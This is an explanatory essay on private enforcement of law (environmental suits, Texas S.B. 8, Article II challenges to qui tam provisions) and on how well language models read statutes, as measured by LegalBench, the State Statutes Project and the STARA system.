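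Anna Mance argued in a 2023 article, *How Private Enforcement Exacerbates Climate Change*, that private suits help interest groups pursue narrow aims at the expense of the environment. Baronia and colleagues agree that opponents of housing, green energy and mass transit have misused the National Environmental Policy Act and the more than 700 environmental private rights of action in state law.

These are rather different problems, though. The federal act requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. It contains no private right of action, so opponents sue the agency under a general statute on administrative procedure, and repealing private rights of action would not stop them. The count of 700 provisions also doesn't show how many suits people brought or how many of those blocked something useful. Some of the provisions let people sue polluters. New Jersey,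 for instance, allows any person to enforce its environmental laws after giving the authorities thirty days' notice.

The worry about democracy is easier to see in S.B. 8, a 2021 Texas statute that banned most abortions, let almost anyone sue a provider, and barred state officials from enforcing it. Abortion was still a constitutional right, and a clinic would normally have defended that right by suing the official in charge of enforcement, but S.B. 8 left no such official to sue. The statute was so hard to challenge because private plaintiffs act independently of officials, the same independence that protects Ana from an unsympathetic governor. California responded with a statute that lets private people sue gun manufacturers.

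The book came out on October 13, 2026. Stanford Law School's *How Americans Enforce the Law* (2026) announces a launch event two days later, with the law professor Eugene Volokh as the discussant. Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Bookworm* (2026) recommended the book that week. In an endorsement for the publisher, Marc Dunkelman, who wrote a book about why America struggles to build things, calls private enforcement a valuable tradition that has "gone off the rails", which is a harsher judgment than Zambrano's own.

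Other critics object to private suits in almost any field. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a think tank, opposes private rights of action in new laws on artificial intelligence. It argues that lawyers who profit from enforcement don't necessarily act in the public interest and often bring expensive cases over technical violations that harmed nobody. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, by contrast, wants lawsuits on behalf of large groups to help enforce such laws. In *Private Enforcement in the Artificial Intelligence Age*, Coleman (2026) recommends Wilf-Townsend's article to other civil procedure scholars.

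Judging private suits field by field, as Zambrano does, seems more promising than either general position, but a count of statutes isn't enough to do it. That requires data on how often people use each provision, how many of the suits have merit, and what the agencies would have done without the suits.

### The president's power to enforce

Some judges think that many private suits are unconstitutional, whether or not they work. Article II of the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". They read this to mean that Congress cannot give part of that job to private people who have suffered no harm. The Supreme Court encouraged the idea in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) when it said that letting unharmed plaintiffs sue freely would infringe on the executive's authority.

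Judge Kevin Newsom developed the argument in a 2022 opinion about Deborah Laufer, a disabled woman who had sued more than fifty hotels over booking websites that lacked information on accessible rooms. She had no plans to stay at the hotel in question. Newsom objected that Laufer was choosing whom to pursue, as a prosecutor does, but was accountable to no one. He also objected that she was enforcing the rights of disabled people in general, and that a better website would benefit the public and not her, since she would never book a room.

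This objection wouldn't apply to Ana's suit, because she is claiming her own wages. It also wouldn't apply to most of the provisions in the 2023 study, because Article II limits what Congress can do with federal power and doesn't restrict whom state legislatures may allow to enforce state law. The objection is aimed mainly at federal environmental suits, some civil rights suits, perhaps class actions, and above all qui tam suits, in which a whistleblower sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money.

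Newsom relied heavily on history, and Baronia and colleagues respond with further historical evidence. They show that Parliament, the colonies, the early states and the first Congresses all passed many statutes that let private people sue over public wrongs. Several states did so while their constitutions gave governors powers much like the president's. English and American officials could drop a criminal prosecution, even one a private person had started. But they had little control over a civil suit for a statutory penalty, because people regarded the claim as the plaintiff's property.

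The paper's most striking example is from 1791. An informer sued a customs officer, Samuel Dodge, for letting a ship unload molasses in the dark. The suit, brought in the name of the United States, sought a $400 fine to be split between the informer and the government. Dodge asked George Washington for a pardon. Washington consulted Alexander Hamilton, and the Treasury advised that the president could forgive the government's share of the fine but not the informer's. Washington and Hamilton both accepted this.

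The case is good evidence that Washington and Hamilton saw nothing improper in such suits. It is weaker evidence that a president could not have stopped one, since cancelling money that an informer has a claim to differs from ending a suit before anyone wins it. Baronia and colleagues also rely mostly on the text of statutes, because less evidence survives of how people used them. Still, the many early statutes that let private people sue are a serious problem for Newsom and his allies, who claim that the founders understood law enforcement to belong exclusively to the executive.

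Adam Steinman, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2025, called it a "compelling must-read". He found the evidence from Massachusetts especially persuasive because the state separated its branches of government at least as strictly as the federal Constitution does, yet still used private enforcement. He also highlighted that Hamilton, shortly after writing the *Federalist Papers*, drafted a New York tax law that informers could enforce. Setzer's *Against the Article II Theory of Standing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of private criminal prosecution. Setzer and Zambrano thank each other in their articles, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

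Baronia and colleagues accept that Article II may be a problem when a private suit amounts to a criminal prosecution, when it enforces the government's own property rights, or when Congress shuts the executive out of a whole area of law, but only if officials lack enough control over the suit. In their survey of federal statutes, they find very little that fails this test. One doubtful case is a provision that lets certain television stations sue satellite companies for carrying their broadcasts without permission, but makes the stations give the Treasury any statutory damages above $1,000. On repeat plaintiffs like Laufer, they note that some offer to settle at once for cash, and they suggest that Congress cap such settlements.

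Courts are now considering the argument in cases under the False Claims Act, an 1863 statute whose qui tam provisions let whistleblowers sue companies that defraud the government. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* (2024), Kathryn Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, became the first judge to hold those provisions unconstitutional under Article II. She reasoned that whistleblowers act as federal officers, whom the government must appoint in the way the Constitution prescribes.

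The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, unanimously set that ruling aside on September 1, 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026), the court held that whistleblowers are not officers and sent the remaining Article II arguments back to Mizelle. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* notes that the court did not decide whether the executive keeps enough control over these suits, although "control" had come up repeatedly at the hearing. Zambrano's history bears most directly on that question. The statute should help the whistleblowers, since it usually lets the government end a suit.

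Two other appeals courts could rule before Mizelle does. The Third Circuit heard a challenge to a $1.64 billion qui tam award in March 2026, according to *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*, from Zambrano's old firm, Cleary Gottlieb. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that another case is pending in the Fifth Circuit. As of September 2026, no federal appeals court had struck the provisions down. Three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the issue, and it takes four to accept a case.

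## Language models that read statutes

The classifier that Zambrano's team built for its 2023 count of state statutes could recognize only one kind of clause. To count criminal penalties instead, a scholar would have had to start again with new hand-labeled examples. A large language model (LLM) needs only a description of what to look for and perhaps a handful of examples. Three of the team's four members, Zambrano, Neel Guha and Austin Peters, also worked on an early attempt to test how well LLMs read law.

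### LegalBench

In August 2022, researchers at Stanford invited people who work in law to contribute tasks for testing language models. A year later, *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) presented 162 tasks from 36 sources and results for 20 models. The tasks cover six kinds of reasoning, four of which follow the steps that American law students learn to use in exam answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best overall.

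| Kind of reasoning | Example | GPT-4's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Does a post on a legal advice forum raise a question about public benefits? | 82.9 |
| Rule-recall | What are the four requirements for certifying a class action? | 59.2 |
| Rule-application | Explain which body of contract law covers the sale of a bicycle. | 82.2 |
| Rule-conclusion | Name that body of law, without explaining. | 89.9 |
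| Interpretation | Does a contract clause give one side the right to audit the other? | 75.2 |
| Rhetorical understanding | Does a sentence in a judge's opinion define a term? | 79.4 |

A person with legal training graded the rule-application answers, and the figure is for explanations free of errors. The weak score on rule-recall fits lawyers' complaints at the time that models misstated the law. These figures are now historical, since GPT-4 is several generations behind current models.

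Zambrano is one of the paper's 40 authors. Asterisks mark Guha, Julian Nyarko, Daniel Ho and Christopher Ré as leads. The other names are in roughly alphabetical order by first name, so Zambrano's place in the list, eleventh, doesn't show how much he contributed. Guha and colleagues write that the paper's authors are the people who contributed tasks, so Zambrano presumably contributed to at least one, but they don't specify which.

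Eight of the tasks test civil procedure, and another asks models to identify private rights of action. The description of that last task lists no author. Zambrano may have worked on it, since the description cites the 2023 state study to explain why the task matters, but Guha and Peters had also worked on that study.

### The private right of action task

The task's creators wrote 100 short clauses by hand, inspired by real state codes. Half contain a private right of action, meaning that they let a private party bring a claim in court. Five randomly chosen clauses were available as examples for the prompt, and the models had to classify the other 95.

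One clause lets the attorney general sue to stop violations of a chapter of the code. The answer to the first question is yes, but the attorney general is a public official, so the clause contains no private right of action. Another clause forbids employers to fire a worker because a creditor is collecting a debt from the worker's paycheck, and gives a fired worker ninety days to sue for twice the lost wages and for the job back. Both answers are yes for this clause, so it contains a private right of action, and Ana's wage statute would qualify for the same reason.

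A third, harder clause makes a laborer who quits early without good cause liable to the employer for any unpaid account. It mentions no court or lawsuit, so a search for "may bring an action" would miss it, but the correct answer is yes because the employer could sue for the money.

GPT-4 scored 99.0 on this task, GPT-3.5 scored 90.6 and Anthropic's Claude-1 scored 88.5. Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly small Google model that anyone could download, scored 94.8, while several other small models scored around 50, little better than guessing. The score averages the results on the two kinds of clause, and there were about 48 of each, so one mistake lowers it by about one point. GPT-4 therefore got one clause wrong and GPT-3.5 about nine. Guha and colleagues thought law students should be nearly perfect at this, so the best model had already reached that level in 2023.

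By October 2024, at least twelve models had more than 90% accuracy on the task, according to a Stanford research center's leaderboard cited by Guha and Zambrano. The task is therefore no longer much use for comparing strong models. Its clauses have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training.

A high score on the benchmark can also overstate how well a model would do on a real code, because half of the benchmark's clauses contain a right to sue, while such clauses are rare in a real code. This difference is largely why so many of GPT-3.5's hits were wrong when Zambrano and two coauthors used it on federal law.

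### The State Statutes Project

In their 2024 essay, Guha and Zambrano propose a public database of all fifty state codes, labeled by a language model. The labels would record a statute's topic, what it does, who enforces it, and whether it depends on federal law or copies a model act. Other academics could suggest labels. If they disagreed about a definition, the database could include several versions, since adding a label takes little extra work once a model does the reading. The Comparative Constitutions Project, which made thousands of constitutional texts available to researchers, inspired the proposal. Stanford's Neukom Center, which Zambrano directs, would host the database.

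Researchers using existing search engines have to guess a statute's wording. Matthew Erie, for example, studied state bills aimed at Chinese citizens by searching for "China", "Chinese", "foreign adversary" and "restricted foreign entity". Guha and Zambrano consider this the best anyone could do with current databases, but the search would miss a bill that referred to foreign state-owned entities instead.

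Broader search terms find more of the relevant statutes, but they also return far too many irrelevant ones for a person to read. Guha and Zambrano therefore first use broad keywords to narrow the 2021 state codes to the statutes that might be relevant. A language model then reads those statutes and classifies each one as belonging to the category or not. Finally, Guha and Zambrano check some or all of the model's selections by hand.

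They tried this on state laws that touch on foreign relations, such as Oklahoma's 2001 Compete with Canada Film Act, which was meant to attract Hollywood productions that might otherwise have gone to Canada. Three of the searches were for specific types of law, and a fourth was for any law that involved foreign countries, people, laws or courts.

| What the search looked for | Flagged | Correct when checked |
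|---|---|---|
| Offices that promote the state's trade abroad | 553 sections | about 80% of a sample |
| Laws about boycotts of particular countries | 78 enactments | 60 (77%) |
| Limits on foreign law or judgments in state courts | 64 enactments | 51 (80%) |
| Any foreign-relations element | 3,027 enactments | about 60% of a sample |

In the broad search, the model flagged 4,716 clauses. Some belonged to the same law, so the authors estimate that these clauses correspond to 3,027 enactments. They then read a sample of 100 provisions and judged that about 60 had a real foreign-relations element. The rest included holidays marking the end of a world war and rules on reporting foreign income. Taking 60% of 3,027 gives 1,816, which they round to 1,800, or 36 per state. (In their introduction they call these 1,800 "clauses", but the calculation uses enactments. The same correction would leave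 about 2,830 clauses.)

A sample of 100 is fairly small. If the authors drew it at random, the true share could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, or a total of about 1,500 to 2,100. Some of the judgments are also debatable, as the authors acknowledge. For example, one Louisiana statute lets the state medical board issue certain temporary permits only to citizens of Canada and the Philippines, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that is foreign relations or ordinary licensing.

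The bigger gap is recall, the share of relevant enactments that the search found. The authors checked a sample of 100 enactments that the model had flagged, which can't be used to estimate how many it missed. If the state codes contain 2,500 enactments with a foreign-relations element, the search found about 1,816 of them, a recall of 73%. If they contain 5,000, recall is only 36%.

Guha and Zambrano acknowledge that their keywords may be incomplete, that a statute may rely on a cross-reference to another part of the code, and that the model may misread the text it is given. Sampling the sections the search rejected would be a slow way to find relevant ones, because they are rare. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, count 1.8 million sections in the state codes. If the search missed 1,000 relevant sections, a person reading at random would have to read about 1,800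 sections to find each one.

The errors also make the trend uncertain. The same method flagged 2,479 enactments in the 2007 codes and 22% more in the 2021 codes, which the paper presents as preliminary evidence that states have become more active in foreign relations. But the paper gives only one precision figure for the broad search. If precision was 73% on the 2007 codes and 60% on the 2021 codes, the true number hardly changed.

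Guha and Zambrano write that LLMs already label legal texts accurately enough for empirical research. Their test supports this for finding laws that nobody knew to look for, because a person can discard the mislabeled ones. It offers less support for counting laws or comparing years.

It is unclear whether the database was ever released. In 2024 a contract prevented the authors from sharing the codes they already had, so they planned to collect the text again from state legislatures' websites. In a CV dated March 2026, Guha (2026) lists the essay and two talks about the project, the later one in March 2025, but no database. This is weak evidence, since a CV might leave out a dataset. Hariri and Ho have released StateCodes, a collection of the statutes of all fifty states and the regulations of 45. It provides the text the project needed, but not the labels.

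### A later system that measures recall

*What Is the Law?* (2025), by Faiz Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, describes the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), another Stanford system that uses language models to find every provision on a legal question. Zambrano is not an author, but co-authors Ho and Surani had also worked on LegalBench, and the team thanks Guha for comments.

The team checked STARA against three lists that people had already compiled: federal crimes, reports that Congress requires, and commissions created by San Francisco's municipal code. With such lists, the team could estimate recall without reading everything the system rejected. For federal crimes, the team also tested general research tools from Google and OpenAI and a survey tool from Westlaw, a legal research service.

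| System | Provisions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 1,983 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 282 | 89% | 14.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 84 | 88% | 4.4% |
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Survey | 113 | 41.5% | 7.2% |

Google's tool had high precision, with nearly nine in ten of its hits correct, but it missed about six of every seven federal crimes.

Surani and colleagues also tested how much each part of their system contributed. A plain language model had a precision of 58% and a recall of 99%. Better instructions raised precision to 76%, and giving the model basic context raised it to 96%. (The full system also scored 96% in this test, slightly below the 98% in the main comparison.)

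The plain model's 58% is close to the 60% in the State Statutes trial, so Guha and Zambrano might have avoided many of their false alarms by showing the model more of the surrounding law. If the plain model's high recall holds for state law, their search probably lost most of what it missed at the keyword stage. However, crimes are much easier to define than foreign relations, so STARA's method might not do as well on their question.

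STARA's recall figure is limited too, because it doesn't count provisions that both STARA and the people who compiled the earlier lists missed. Those lists lacked hundreds of provisions that STARA found. STARA's three tests covered federal and city law, not state law. The team has published the surveys that STARA compiled and offers the tool to researchers on request.

Hariri and Ho did test models on state law, with harder questions. About six Labor Department lawyers spend roughly six months comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws, and Hariri and Ho turned one edition of their report into 3,700 questions and answers. The best of five models got 68% right. One model correctly read Colorado's threshold for counting as an employer as 20 days, but read almost the same words in the federal statute as 20 weeks. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

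### What a legal benchmark can tell a lawyer

LegalBench acknowledges its limits. Its tasks have one correct answer each, involve no long documents, and mostly concern American law. Each task tests a single step of reasoning, whereas a lawyer has to work through all the steps on the same facts. The paper also warns against treating a good score as enough reason to deploy a model.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that the tasks begin after a lawyer would already have done part of the job. High scores may be a reasonable guide for lawyers who use a model on a client's behalf, but nobody has established how the scores relate to results for people without a lawyer. If Ana asked a chatbot about her pay, she might describe her manager's temper at length and forget to mention that she worked fifty hours. Likewise, the model never has to find the clause in the private right of action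 task. This objection seems right, and it matters for the state courts Zambrano studies, where many people have no lawyer.

The criticism in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) also applies to lawyers. A benchmark is informative about a case only if the case resembles it in task, scale and type of document, and usually no public benchmark is similar enough. For example, a score of 99 on short handwritten clauses is little help to a judge who needs to know whether a model found the right emails among a million.

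Newer benchmarks use more realistic work, such as open-ended legal documents, which experts assess. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts score each answer against a set of criteria in some benchmarks and choose the better of two answers in others, and the field has not settled on a method. The expert judgments collected for these benchmarks have also tended to remain private.

Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There's No Free Benchmark*, still want more public benchmarks for legal AI, because there is so little information about how commercial products work and how well they perform. They also warn that interested parties can capture a benchmark, water it down or abuse it. Ties to industry arise easily. One LegalBench author, for example, worked at Casetext, a legal software company that also helped the team evaluate GPT-4. Nothing suggests that this affected the results. The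 2026 paper recommends no single design, since the right one depends on the money and expertise available.

Zambrano is not an author of that paper, and he appears to have made no public statement in 2025 or 2026 about AI in courts, AI liability or AI regulation.
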